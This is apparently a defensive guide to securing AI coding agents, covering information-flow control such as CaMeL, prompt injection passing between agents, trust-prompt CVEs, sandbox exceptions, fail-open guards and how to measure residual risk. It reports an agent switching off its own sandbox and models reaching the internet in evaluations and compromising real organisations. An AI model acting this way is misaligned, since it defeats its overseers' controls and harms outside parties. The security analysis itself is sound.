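*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the prompt injections in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found a much larger drop in task performance on AssetOpsBench, where several agents work together on industrial maintenance tasks. Across five models, giving each agent CaMeL lowered task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the average drop was 13.4 points.

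Most of the failures arose because the model had to write its program before seeing any data. An ordinary agent can change its approach after an unexpected result, but a CaMeL agent can follow only the branches already in its program. Although AssetOpsBench doesn't measure this, coding may suffer more than maintenance work, since an agent often has to read a test's error message before it knows which file to open.

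#### Several agents

CaMeL's protection can also fail when agents give each other work. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each with CaMeL, and asked them to send a coworker a summary of job applications. An instruction planted in the database couldn't change the plans of the first two agents. But the coordinating agent put the summary, which contained the planted instruction, into its request to the third agent. The third agent treated the whole request as a trusted instruction, so it also sent the data to an outside address. Anthropic warns of the same problem when one agent trusts another's output more than it would trust the original source.

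The repair is to send instructions and data separately, so that the receiving agent's planning model never reads the data. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and none with the repair. Almost all the successful attacks without CaMeL were against two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so the benchmark can't show how much protection CaMeL adds for that model. All these tests ran without data policies, so the results cover the choice of actions but not the control of leaks.

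The data tracking also has known gaps. If the program chooses a subject line based on whether a complaint mentions a refund, the subject line reveals something about the complaint even though it contains none of the complaint's text. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that CaMeL's interpreter misses some dependencies of this kind. The original CaMeL can also leak information by retrying after a policy check fails, for much the same reason that refusals leak information. Peters-Gill and colleagues' version doesn't retry.

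#### Labels that spread too far

Labels can also spread until they block useful work, a problem known as label creep. If the second of 20 calls in a session reads customer data, and everything the model writes afterwards inherits the label "secret", the remaining 18 calls all carry it. A rule against sending secret data would then block a harmless request for an exchange rate.

Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated this for groups of agents, without using a language model. With five agents and four sensitive calls in a 20-call task, routing all messages through a central coordinator raised the share of affected calls by about five percentage points compared with direct communication. Keeping the sensitive calls with particular agents reduced the spread, as did using more agents. But if every agent can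 contact every other, going from 5 to 20 agents raises the number of connections to monitor from 10 to 190. They conclude that better system design can't fully prevent the problem, so a system also needs a safe way to remove labels.

Finer labels are another partial solution. *AgentKernel* (2026) labels each item in an agent's memory separately instead of giving the whole session one label. This lets more work continue, but an attacker may write text that obscures where an item came from, so that the item gets too weak a label. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests labels that estimate how much of the original information a result contains. Such estimates would lose some of the certainty that makes deterministic rules attractive.

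Removing a label requires a judgement about meaning. A rule can check that a summary has at most 100 words, but not that it omits everything confidential. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) calls for automated rules that remove labels safely. If Mira decides herself, she gets another approval prompt, with the usual problems of such prompts.

Some later systems restrict agents less than CaMeL does. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes FIDES, which hides selected data from the planning model, and reports a modest loss of utility on AgentDojo. ELBA, from *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), lets the model that reads untrusted data use tools when the labels permit it. On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, ELBA completed about twice as many tasks as CaMeL with policies on and about 15% more with policies off. This comparison covers only a single set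 of office tasks.

Mira can get part of the benefit without tracking labels. She can work with customer data in a sandbox that has no network access and use a second sandbox for tasks that need the network. Each sandbox needs its own copy of the workspace, because otherwise an agent could write customer data to a file in the first sandbox and send it out from the second. She also has to review whatever she moves from the first copy to the second.

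### Two lists for Mira's agent

Mira's first list contains every program and service that reads the agent's output. To find them, she can have Linux log which processes outside the sandbox open files in the workspace during a normal working day. She should then add any that read the output only occasionally, such as the nightly job and the process for publishing the shop.

For each reader, she notes what the agent's files can make it do and with whose permissions.

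| Reader | What the agent's files can affect | Permissions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editor | Which programs it starts | Mira's | Make project settings read-only for the agent |
| Git | Which scripts run on a commit | Mira's | Make hooks and configuration read-only |
| Builds and tests | All the code they run | Mira's | Run them in the sandbox, even by hand |
| Nightly job | How many orders it deletes | Access to the live orders | Make the job stop before any unusually large deletion |
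| Web server | What the public can read | Public access to published files | Review changed pages before publishing |
| Next agent session | The instructions it receives | The agent's | Let only Mira edit the instruction file |

The second list contains every function available at each permitted destination. The best place to start is the service's documentation, since the domain name is almost no guide to what an account holder can do there. Mira's harness contacts the model from outside the command sandbox, so the sandbox doesn't need access to the model provider.

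| Destination | Function Mira needs | Other functions to check | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code host | Fetch her own repository | Uploads to other accounts, public comments | Allow only reads from her repository, and let Mira upload changes herself |
| Package source | Download approved packages | Downloads of any other package, including ones that run code on installation | Use a local copy with approved packages only |
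| Exchange-rate service | Request one rate | Free-text fields, storage of queries | Have the harness send a fixed query |

For each function, she should also check which account receives the data, whose credential the request uses, and whether the server can contact another address. If she can't find out, she should leave the destination off the allowlist or use the service herself outside the agent's session.

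The tests need a disposable copy of the project, invented customer data and two accounts that Mira controls:

- Send a harmless file to the permitted service with the second account's credential. The proxy should reject the request, and the file should not appear in the second account.
- Try a function that the task doesn't need, such as posting a public comment, with the correct credential. The request should fail.
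- Have the agent try to change a setting so that the editor would create a marker file outside the workspace. The change should fail, and no marker should appear when Mira opens the project.
- Put a harmless instruction in a web page that the agent reads, then start a new session. The new session should not receive it as an instruction from Mira.

Mira should update the lists and repeat the tests when she installs an editor extension, adds a destination or gives an existing credential more permissions.

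## Errors in the guards and their configuration

A correct path guard doesn't help if the harness runs a project's code before loading the guard, or if a typo in a settings file turns the guard off. An assessor should check what the harness and sandbox do at start-up, which exceptions they allow, how they behave when something breaks, how they are configured, and whether the policy is right.

### Project settings that took effect too early

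When a user first opens a folder, a coding agent usually asks whether they trust the folder, because a project can contain settings for the agent, including hooks that run commands automatically. Three flaws in Claude Code let project content take effect before the user had answered, according to MITRE's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025) and two entries in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), *CVE-2025-59536* (2025) and *CVE-2026-21852*.

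| Flaw | What could happen before the user trusted the folder | Fixed in version |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-65099 | Project code ran through plugins for the package manager Yarn (3.0 or later) | 1.0.39 |
| CVE-2025-59536 | Code contained in the project ran | 1.0.111 |
| CVE-2026-21852 | Project settings redirected Claude Code's requests to another server, which could expose the user's API key | 2.0.65 |

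All earlier versions were affected. The victim had to open a malicious project, which is when a trust prompt should help. Severity scores are a poor guide to which flaw to fix first. CVE-2026-21852 scores 5.3 ("medium") on CVSS version 4.0, but Rashidi reports a score of 7.5 on version 3.1.

Anthropic describes three reports of this kind, received between mid-2025 and January 2026, without giving their CVE numbers. In the most direct case, a developer downloads a repository to review a proposed change, and a hook in its settings runs as soon as Claude Code starts. Anthropic fixed all three by making Claude Code wait until the user accepts the trust prompt before reading or running the project's configuration. SecurityWeek credits the security company Check Point with finding the hook problem. Check Point also found that project settings could override the user's approval of external tools.

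In CVE-2025-59536, the harness did things in the wrong order, however quickly the user answered the trust prompt. Rashidi compares this to a time-of-check to time-of-use race, but a race depends on timing, so ordering flaws like this one are easier to test for. The three fixes in the table came in different releases, so fixing one piece of code that read project files too early evidently left others in place. A safer design sends every read of project settings through one function, which refuses until the harness has recorded that the user trusts the project.

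If Mira adds project settings to her harness, she can test whether they take effect before she trusts a folder. She creates a folder with one setting that creates a marker file and another that contacts a server she controls. She starts the harness there and leaves the trust prompt unanswered. No marker should appear, and the server should receive nothing. She then accepts the prompt and checks that both settings work, because misspelled settings would also have done nothing in the first test.

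### Running a blocked command again without the sandbox

Some harnesses let the user rerun a failed command outside the sandbox. This exception appeared in the 41 reports of ill-fitting sandboxes from Zhong and colleagues.

A sandbox affects only the operations it blocks. If Mira accepts every offer to rerun a blocked command outside the sandbox, she gets almost the same protection as with no sandbox. If she accepts 93% of the offers at random, the sandbox stops only 7% of the harmful commands it initially blocked.

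The exception often allows much more than the command needs. Suppose `python -m pytest` fails because it has to write to a cache folder in Mira's home folder. She only needs to permit writes to that folder, but rerunning the tests outside the sandbox gives them access to everything she can reach. Common sandboxing tools make the narrower exception awkward to grant. According to Zhong and colleagues, Docker and bubblewrap fix the visible paths at launch, and a process under Landlock can add restrictions but not remove them. The harness can still start a new sandbox with write access to the cache folder.

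Any rerun also repeats the steps that succeeded the first time. If the tests created a sample order before they failed, the second run creates another. The prompt should therefore list what the first run changed.

Exceptions can also stay in place after they are needed. One Cursor user in Zhong and colleagues' collection turned off delete protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. An exception should expire as soon as the command that needed it has finished.

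A sandbox's protection also depends on which component can exempt commands from it. Anthropic explains that in Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command, so a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's approval can let a command run outside the sandbox. In the first version of Cowork, the whole agent ran inside a virtual machine, and no outside process could grant exceptions.

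An agent may even exempt itself from the sandbox. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* describes research from October 2026 in which Forever Security examined the built-in browsers of five coding assistants. One agent responded to a blocked command by switching the sandbox off and trying again. Anthropic and Microsoft declined Forever's reports about other flaws in these browsers, saying that users decide whether to trust a project folder. Gal Weizman of Forever replied that everyone presses "Trust" because the tool is unusable otherwise. Anthropic did accept a report that another company, Noma Security, filed a day after Forever's.

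The vendors have a point, since a developer who trusts a project will usually run its build, which can do as much damage. But most people have to answer the prompt before they've read the project, and one answer covers both whether the agent may edit the files and whether the project's own settings may take effect. A harness could ask about these separately. A written promise that applies "provided that the user trusts only safe projects" relies on an assumption that Weizman says is usually false.

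Mira should keep the sandbox settings where neither the agent nor a sandboxed command can write. To test this, she can ask the agent to finish a harmless task that the sandbox blocks, then compare the settings before and after.

### What a guard does when it breaks

A guard fails open if it allows requests it can't check, and fails closed if it denies them. The table compares the two for Mira's harness, assuming she has added a command sandbox and a file that holds her rules.

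| Fault | Failing open | Failing closed |
|---|---|---|
| The harness restarts and loses its recorded hashes | An edit may overwrite Mira's own change | The agent has to read the file again |
| The rules file has a syntax error | The harness starts without her rules | The harness refuses to start and gives the line number |
| The approval window crashes | The command runs without her consent | The command doesn't run |
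| The command filter times out | An unchecked command runs | The harness asks her or refuses |
| The sandbox program is missing | Commands run with all her privileges | Commands stop, but the agent can still read and edit files |

Programmers often make a guard fail open by accident. Suppose the code sets the decision to "allow" and changes it to "deny" if a rule is violated. If a rule crashes and the harness catches the error and continues, the decision is still "allow". It is safer to start with "deny" and change it to "allow" only after every rule has run and passed.

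If the harness treats a missing list file as an empty list, a missing allowlist blocks everything, which Mira will notice within a minute, but a missing denylist blocks nothing, and she may not notice for months. A misspelled setting can be just as hard to notice. If she types `max_charz = 10000` and the harness ignores names it doesn't recognise, she has no size cap. The harness should reject unknown names and display the active rules when it starts.

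Failing open can be dangerous even when faults are rare, because an attacker may be able to cause them on purpose. Suppose the command filter times out on 1 in 1,000 commands, and 1 in 1,000 commands is harmful. If the two are unrelated, about one command in a million is both harmful and unchecked. But an attacker who learns what makes the filter time out can get every harmful command through.

Failing closed has drawbacks too, especially if one fault stops everything. In the first version of Cowork, any failure while the virtual machine was starting made the product unusable. Anthropic therefore moved the agent loop out of the virtual machine and left code execution inside. If the virtual machine fails now, the agent can't run code in it but can still talk to the user and help find the fault. Anthropic considers the effect on security minimal because the virtual machine still limits which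 files and network addresses the code can reach. However, the loop now runs on the user's computer, so a flaw in it could do more damage than before.

A guard that denies a request should also leave a record that somebody will see. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI, 2026) recommends alerts for repeated violations, blocked network traffic and any attempt to change the sandbox's settings, with the records kept where the agent can't write. Strong isolation can make monitoring harder. Companies found that their security software couldn't inspect Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic currently addresses this with event logs that administrators can retrieve afterwards, which is slower than live monitoring.

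To find out how the guards fail, the tester has to break them on purpose. In a disposable copy of her setup, Mira can delete the rules file, force-close the approval window and rename the sandbox program. After each change, she can request a harmless operation that her rules forbid.

### Test environments with an open connection

Anthropic tests its models' hacking skills in simulated networks that are supposed to have no internet connection. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a review of 141,006 runs found six in which Claude had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Irregular, an evaluation partner, had supplied the environments. Neither company knew that a misconfiguration had given the machines internet access, and the prompt told Claude that it had none.

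Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta and OpenAI also compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular, which emphasised that this was not a "sandbox escape". According to ComplexDiscovery, Meta confirmed that a misconfiguration by its evaluator had given its model Muse Spark 1.1 internet access.

Irregular's description is accurate but not reassuring. The models didn't have to break through anything, so a stronger sandbox with the same open connection would have made no difference. Anthropic says checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the logs live would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

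In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January 2026, that its first search had missed because it overlooked a set of transcripts. In a wider search of about 481 million transcripts, Anthropic looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, then had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts that contained them. It found no other cases of similar or worse severity.

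Anthropic also corrected its July explanation, which had called the incidents closer to operational failures than to model failures. It now says the models also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, but it still believes the incidents wouldn't have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It has since made several changes:

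- Evaluators should verify before every evaluation that the sandbox permits only a connection to the model's own service, unless the evaluation needs internet access.
- A classifier watches for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.
- High-risk internal evaluations run in stronger isolation.
- Prompts state limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") and no longer as claims about the environment.
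- Partners should first have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox, under close supervision and without internet access.

Anthropic also found various misconfigurations in its own sandboxes that models had made use of, although none led to a compromise of outside systems.

Extra layers help less if the same error can defeat several of them. When Anthropic tested its new monitors on the three original incidents, the live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. But monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed one incident, because that reasoning led them, like the model, to treat the environment as a simulation. The result of a connection test doesn't depend on the model's reasoning.

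CoSAI recommends checking before each run that the sandbox enforces its policy, because "Security controls need unit tests". Mira can do this with a short script run inside the sandbox. It tries to contact one permitted address and one forbidden server that she controls, then tries to write one file in the workspace and another outside it. The test passes if only the permitted operations succeed. If the script tried only the forbidden server, the test would also pass when the network was down.

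### Rules that faithfully enforce the wrong thing

If Mira sets the permitted root to `/home/mira` instead of `/home/mira/shop`, the guard gives the agent access to her whole home folder, even though it resolves every link and compares every path component correctly. Tests that read the root from the same settings file still pass.

Every enforcement mechanism in Rashidi's July 2026 review rests on the assumption that the policy author makes no mistakes. None of the studies examines policies that are accidentally too permissive, contradict themselves, or grant too much because a hurried author avoided the extra work of writing a narrower rule.

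Published attack success rates depend on the policy as well as the mechanism that enforces it. Rashidi cites a system called the Open Agent Passport, which reduced attackers' success from 74.6% to 0% under a strict policy. With a careless policy, the same mechanism could allow the attacks even if it enforced the policy correctly.

Rashidi suspects that mistakes in writing policies cause at least as much real-world risk as failures to enforce them, and cites Chen and Lin's study of incomplete denylists. The review classifies that study as evidence of weak enforcement, but the study supports the argument even better as evidence of bad policies, because a filter can enforce every rule as written while the rules omit most of the commands that matter.

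The gap is probably somewhat smaller than Rashidi suggests. Zhong and colleagues name rigid policies as a cause in 130 of their 290 reports, some because the policy was too permissive and others because it was so strict that users bypassed it. Yan's experiment measured how well people's own standing rules protected them. Rashidi checked papers against their abstracts and could easily have missed findings that appear only in the full text.

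CoSAI describes a policy error that ABC Australia reported in August 2026, in which a consumer's AI agent cancelled a stranger's gym reservation. The agent had permission to use the booking service, and the service didn't check whose reservation it was cancelling. A stronger sandbox wouldn't have helped, because the permission covered which function the agent could call but not whose booking it could change.

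A correct policy can also become wrong. If Mira forbids edits to `prices.py` on the live machine and then moves the tax rate to `tax.py`, the rule keeps protecting a file that no longer matters. She can look for such rules by recording the harm each rule is meant to prevent and checking whether the rule still prevents it.

Before changing a rule, she should list some requests that it must allow and some that it must deny, preferably with a colleague who hasn't seen the rule. She can then replay old session logs under both versions of the policy and read every request that one version allows and the other denies. This comparison would reveal a root of `/home/mira` if an old session contained a refused request for another folder in her home directory.

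### Are custom parts weaker than mature isolation?

Anthropic reports from experience with its products that the weakest layer is the one a company builds itself. It says that established components have been dependable: seccomp, the hypervisor that runs its virtual machines, and gVisor, which puts a separate kernel between a container and the host. Its own allowlist proxy failed in the Cowork case. This pattern is plausible, since capable attackers have been testing the established components for much longer.

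The Cowork case is weaker evidence than it seems, however, because the proxy applied its allowlist as written. A mature proxy with the same allowlist would have allowed the same upload. The case shows that a company's own policy can fail in a way that buying better software doesn't fix.

Mature software also has flaws. Rashidi cites CVE-2024-21626, a flaw in runc, the program that starts containers on many systems. Runc left open a reference to a host folder, which let a crafted container reach the host's files. A patch exists, but it protects only the machines that have it installed. CoSAI reports that in July 2026, OpenAI's models left a sealed test environment through unknown flaws in Artifactory, an established program for storing software packages. A sandbox's isolation depends on every service the sandbox can still reach, including those that nobody thinks of as part of it.

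Mature components can also fail if someone misconfigures them. CoSAI describes a sandbox whose seccomp filter lacked a check that the kernel's documentation had recommended for a decade. Several models found the gap without prompting.

Outside evidence comes from Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, a contest that pays researchers for demonstrating unknown flaws. Its organiser, the Zero Day Initiative, added a category for coding agents, with Claude Code, Codex and Cursor as targets. According to Rashidi, an entry had to exploit a flaw in the agent through a common use of it. The rules excluded attacks that only manipulated the model and attacks that needed the agent's protections switched off.

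Contest entrants demonstrated flaws in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. A single bug in Codex earned $40,000, and two entries succeeded against Cursor. Several attempts on Claude Code and Codex used flaws the vendor already knew about. Across all its categories, the contest paid $1,298,250 for 47 previously unknown flaws.

These results support Anthropic's suspicion of the newer code around the model, because the flaws had to be in the agent products themselves and reachable in normal use. They can't show how much safer kernels and hypervisors are, since contestants choose their targets and nobody counts the hours spent on failed attempts.

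Mira should still prefer an established sandbox to one she builds herself, because many more people look for its flaws and somebody else writes the patches. CoSAI suggests setting requirements that a user can verify and advises against demanding flawless software. Such requirements include no known exploitable flaw in any component that enforces the isolation, a measured time to install patches, and a named substitute protection for when a patch has to wait.

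### What different checks can find

The trusted code is all the code that has to work for a guarantee to hold, and errors in it are easier to find by reading when it is small. Copilot's command rules take up 5,600 lines, while Chinaei's whole monitor takes up about 910. If both had one error per 1,000 lines, the first would contain about six errors and the second about one. But small code can still enforce a bad policy, for example if one line sets the wrong root.

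Property-based tests check that a general statement holds for thousands of generated inputs. For Mira's harness, useful statements include "if the guard allows a path, the file that opens is inside the workspace", "adding a deny rule never makes the guard allow a request it previously refused" and "if any rule crashes, the guard denies the request". These tests are good at finding coding errors and guards that fail open.

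Generated tests can miss faults that only rare inputs trigger. If a share *q* of the generated inputs triggers a fault, *n* independent tests find it with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. With 10,000 tests, that is more than 99.99% for a fault that affects one input in a thousand, but only about 1% for one that affects one in a million. The generator should therefore produce many links, parent-folder steps, missing files and unusual characters, since purely random text would rarely contain them. The tests also can't detect an error in the statement they check, such as a root of `/home/mira`, which would make "inside the workspace" true of far too many files.

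Independent reviewers are more likely to find such errors because they don't share the author's assumptions. Check Point, an outside company, found flaws in Anthropic's Claude Code. Reviewers should receive the code and a description of what the guard is supposed to guarantee, and they should check what happens before it starts and which routes bypass it. Outside help can also create gaps if each side assumes that the other has checked something. Anthropic attributes the open internet connection to a misunderstanding with its partner. A review should therefore name the person who tests each boundary.

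Re-testing after updates finds old flaws that have returned, defaults that have changed and settings that a new version no longer recognises. Mira should keep every test that has failed and run the whole set after any update to the harness, the sandbox, the kernel or the model. Model updates matter because a more capable model may find a gap that was already in her settings.

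## Measuring and reporting the risk that remains

Mira can correct every error she finds in her guards and still not know whether the agent is safe enough for the live shop. To decide, she needs to know the residual risk, which is the likelihood and severity of the harm that could still occur with the guards in place. She also needs to know how much useful work the guards block, since a harness that denied every call would have no residual risk.

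### Preparing the test

Test results apply only to the system that was tested. Mira therefore records the versions of the harness, model, sandbox and operating system, and keeps a copy of all settings. Before testing, she also lists the harms that could occur, such as leaked customer addresses, a deleted order history or a wrong charge on every order, and how each could happen. A list written after the tests would probably contain only the harms her rules address.

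The tests need three kinds of tasks:

- Ordinary tasks come from Mira's past requests, such as changing a price or repairing a page. They measure how much work the guards block.
- Mistakes come from a script that takes the model's place and sends wrong requests, such as an edit in `/home/mira/shop-old`. The script can test a guard against an error that the model makes only once in a thousand sessions.
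- Attacks come from a person who has read the rules and changes approach after each refusal.

Together, the tasks should use every route by which the agent can act, because a guard checks only the actions that pass through it. If all of Mira's tests used the edit tool, her path guard could get a perfect score even if commands could write anywhere. *guardscope* (2026) lists 15 routes an agent can use and eight arrangements of controls, from a gateway in front of the harness to the operating system's kernel. It predicts from a control's source code which routes the control can check, then compares the prediction with a kernel record of what happened.

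### Marked files and a separate scorer

Mira plants files, each containing a different random string, in places the agent shouldn't read or change. If a string arrives at her test server, she knows which file leaked. The kernel can log every process that opens one of these files, and comparing hashes taken before and after a run reveals any change. These checks score an action by its effect, as Chen and Lin did for commands, and don't depend on the agent's own account.

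The guards' logs aren't enough either. In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) tested an agent that has to upload a status report from a sandbox without network access, using a mediator on the host that sends approved requests for it. They scored each run from saved files and the receiving server's record of what arrived. The mediator made ordinary uploads possible again, but it also delivered secrets that an injected instruction had added to requests for the approved service, and a log of approved destinations would not have shown the leak.

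The agent must not be able to reach the scorer. *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) describes attacks on coding benchmarks that run their grading code in the environment where the agent worked, or that rely on files the agent wrote. A stronger sandbox wouldn't prevent these attacks, because they use only access that the benchmark grants. Mira can shut down the virtual machine after each run and examine a copy of its disk on another machine.

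### Runs with and without each guard

If an attack fails without guards, its failure with guards is not evidence that they work. *Names Are Not Objects* (2026) therefore first ran its 74 attacks against an undefended agent, and all of them succeeded.

Two tests with 720 attempts each show why it matters how often attacks succeed without the safeguard. In Trajectory Labs' test of auto mode, no attack succeeded, but hardly any did without auto mode either. *APPA* (2026), which describes a system that tracks the flow of information through an agent, also reports no successful attacks. Its result is much better evidence of protection, because attacks succeeded in 30.0% to 39.5% of runs with enforcement off, and at that rate more than 200 of the 720 attempts would probably have succeeded.

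A test of a guard should compare runs that differ only in whether the guard is on. *AgentCap* (2026) uses the same tasks, attacks, model settings and scoring with and without its permission system. It reports how many tasks the agent completes without an attack, how many it completes during one, and how many attacks succeed.

With four guards, Mira needs ten conditions: no guards, each guard alone (four conditions), all guards except one (four conditions), and all guards together. Removing one guard at a time isn't enough, because if two guards stop the same attack, removing either one changes nothing and both look useless.

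A guard may also have no measurable effect. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) tested enforcement gates on tau2-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, and found no significant effect.

Blocked work needs its own score because a low attack success rate may only mean that the agent can't do much. With APPA's enforcement on, agents completed 64.2% to 76.7% of their tasks, compared with 90.0% to 92.5% with it off. On another benchmark, researchers separately removed two mechanisms that help the agent recover after a refusal. The attack success rate stayed at zero both times, but task completion fell to 35.0% in one case and 56.5% in the other.

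A small change to a rule can alter what it blocks. In a 12-run experiment, Singh and Srinivasa required uploads to match an exact format. The rule stopped both attacks but also rejected both harmless variations in formatting. In a four-run follow-up, they converted uploads to a standard form before checking them, which let the harmless ones through and still stopped the attacks. These runs are too few to estimate error rates, but they were enough to find a fault in the rule and a way to fix it.

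When attacks are rare, a monitoring system can interrupt far more harmless sessions than attacks. Rashidi cites one such system, Agent-Sentry, that stopped 94.3% of otherwise successful injections and allowed 95.1% of harmless runs. Suppose 10 of 10,000 sessions contain such an injection. At those rates, the system would stop about 9 of them and interrupt about 490 harmless sessions. Whether that is acceptable depends on how disruptive an interruption is and how much damage a successful attack does.

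### Agreement, evidence and damage

An agent can agree to a harmful request without carrying it out, or do damage after giving an acceptable answer elsewhere. *SafeClawBench* (Tian, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures three outcomes on the same 600 invented cases. There are 100 cases for each of six types of problem: direct prompt injection, indirect prompt injection, instructions in tool results, poisoned memory, extraction of protected information, and ambiguous requests that invite a dangerous guess.

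The semantic score is the share of cases in which the model's answer goes along with the attacker's goal, as judged by another model. "Semantic" refers here to the meaning of the answer, so the score doesn't measure semantic harm. For this test, the agent has descriptions of its tools but can't use them. Failed answers are then audited for evidence of harm, such as a planted secret or a commitment to an unsafe action. The sandbox score comes from a separate run in which the model has working tools for files, email, databases, memory, the web and code. Fixed code checks that run for harmful changes.

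The table gives the results without added safety instructions.

| Model | Goes along with the attack | Evidence of harm in the answer | Harm in the sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.0% | 5.3% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 23.8% | 6.7% | 2.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 27.5% | 20.0% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 35.5% | 22.2% | 1.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 44.2% | 29.8% | 11.3% |
| All five | 28.0% | 16.8% | 4.1% |

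Qwen3.6-Plus has the second-worst semantic score but the second-best sandbox score. A buyer who looked only at the models' answers would rank it below GLM-5.1, even though GLM-5.1 did three times as much damage when given working tools.

The measured benefit of a defence also depends on which score is used. A layered set of safety instructions cut semantic failures from 28.0% to 9.1%, a drop of about two thirds, but harm in the sandbox fell by 39%, from 124 to 76 of 3,000 runs. A much longer set of instructions had almost the same semantic failure rate, but the audit found evidence of harm in 160 cases instead of 119.

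Across all 12,000 matched pairs of semantic and sandbox results (five models, four sets of instructions and 600 cases), the semantic result was nearly useless for predicting whether the sandbox run would do damage. Harm occurred in 2.9% of the cases that passed on the semantic score and 3.1% of those that failed. Of the 347 sandbox runs with harm, 291 (84%) belonged to cases that had passed, which is roughly what chance would produce, since about 85% of all cases passed.

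Tian and colleagues caution against treating the 291 cases as judge errors, because the judge never saw the sandbox runs. The two runs used different prompts and tool formats, and a model can behave differently each time. A second judging model agreed with the first on 96.1% of answers, so disagreement over the wording doesn't explain the gap.

The benchmark is more useful to Mira as a scoring method than as a forecast. All its defences are instructions to the model, not rules in code, and its cases are a stress test rather than a sample of real sessions. It also contains little evidence about harmless work being blocked, because the check on harmless requests has only 42 tasks and used older versions of four of the five models.

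Mira should also record separately whether the agent agreed to a harmful request, whether it attempted the action, and whether the effect occurred. If the agent often attempts harm and one guard stops it every time, she will record no harmful effects, but the shop depends entirely on that guard. She will also miss any effect she doesn't check for. Comparing marked files wouldn't reveal a wrong shipping charge, so she needs a sample order that tests the charge.

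### No failures in 300 runs

Suppose no harm gets past Mira's guards in 300 independent runs. If the true failure rate were *p*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1%. At any higher rate, the chance of at least one failure would exceed 95%, so this is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. When no failures occur, 3 divided by the number of runs is a good approximation of this bound.

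| Independent runs without a failure | 95% upper bound | Failures per 10,000 sessions at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

A company whose 500 developers each run one session per working day has about 10,000 sessions a month. A test of 300 runs with no failures is compatible with an average of up to 100 failures a month at that volume. The real number may be zero, but the test can't establish that. 300 runs are far too few if each failure wipes a database, but they may be plenty if each failure takes two minutes to undo.

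The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and resemble later use. If Mira runs 30 tasks ten times each and every repetition of a task turns out the same way, she has 30 independent results, not 300, and the bound is 9.5%. Sending the same request to a deterministic guard 300 times gives her only one independent result.

Pooling different models can hide the same problem. *APPA*'s 720 runs give a bound of about 0.4%, but they cover three models and two prompt settings. If the runs are evenly divided, each combination of model and prompt setting has 120, and the bound for someone who uses only one combination is 2.5%.

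If a run fails and Mira fixes the guard, repeating the same 300 tasks only tests whether the fix works on those tasks. She needs 300 new tasks to claim a 1% bound for the repaired guard.

### Layers that miss the same cases

Suppose one layer misses 10% of harmful actions and another misses 17%. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.10 × 0.17, or 1.7%. But if the second layer misses everything the first one misses, the combined rate is 10%, and the second layer adds nothing. In general, the combined rate is the first layer's miss rate multiplied by the second layer's miss rate on the harmful actions the first one missed.

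Two layers probably don't fail independently if they use the same information. A command filter and a human reviewer who see only `python -m pytest` will both miss a harmful test file. *AgentBouncer* (2026) describes the same weakness in other defences that examine only prompts and tool calls. A sandbox that limits writes is less likely to fail in the same cases.

In Anthropic's test with planted commands, 110 of the 1,053 commands got past both the testers and the automated reviewer. If their misses were independent, their separate catch rates would put that number at about 100, so the test shows some dependence. The difference is small here because the testers caught so few commands.

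To measure the overlap, Mira can run every harmful test case through every layer, even if an earlier layer blocked it. With 200 cases, the two layers in the example would miss 20 and 34. If their misses were independent, she would expect both layers to miss the same three or four cases, but the real number could be anything from 0 to 20. She should report the number she finds and read those cases, since they may have a common cause that a third layer could address.

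### Why an adaptive attacker invalidates the rate

A failure rate on fixed tests is an average over cases the tester chose. If a guard blocks 297 of 300 attacks, its measured failure rate is 1%. An attacker who discovers one of the other three can use it every time, so the guard's failure rate against that attacker is 100%. The 1% would describe real attacks only if attackers picked their methods at random from the same 300.

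Singh and Srinivasa found such a weakness by adding more attacks to their tests. One filter searched uploads for complete lines from the secret file. It blocked no ordinary uploads, but two of the added attacks got past it by sending the secret in a slightly different form. Repeating tests that sent only whole lines would not have revealed this.

Replaying recorded sessions has the same limit. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* applies several policies to the same recorded behaviour, which makes the comparison fair. But the recorded agent can't respond to a refusal, so a policy that blocks its first attempt may appear to stop an attack that a live agent would have completed on its second.

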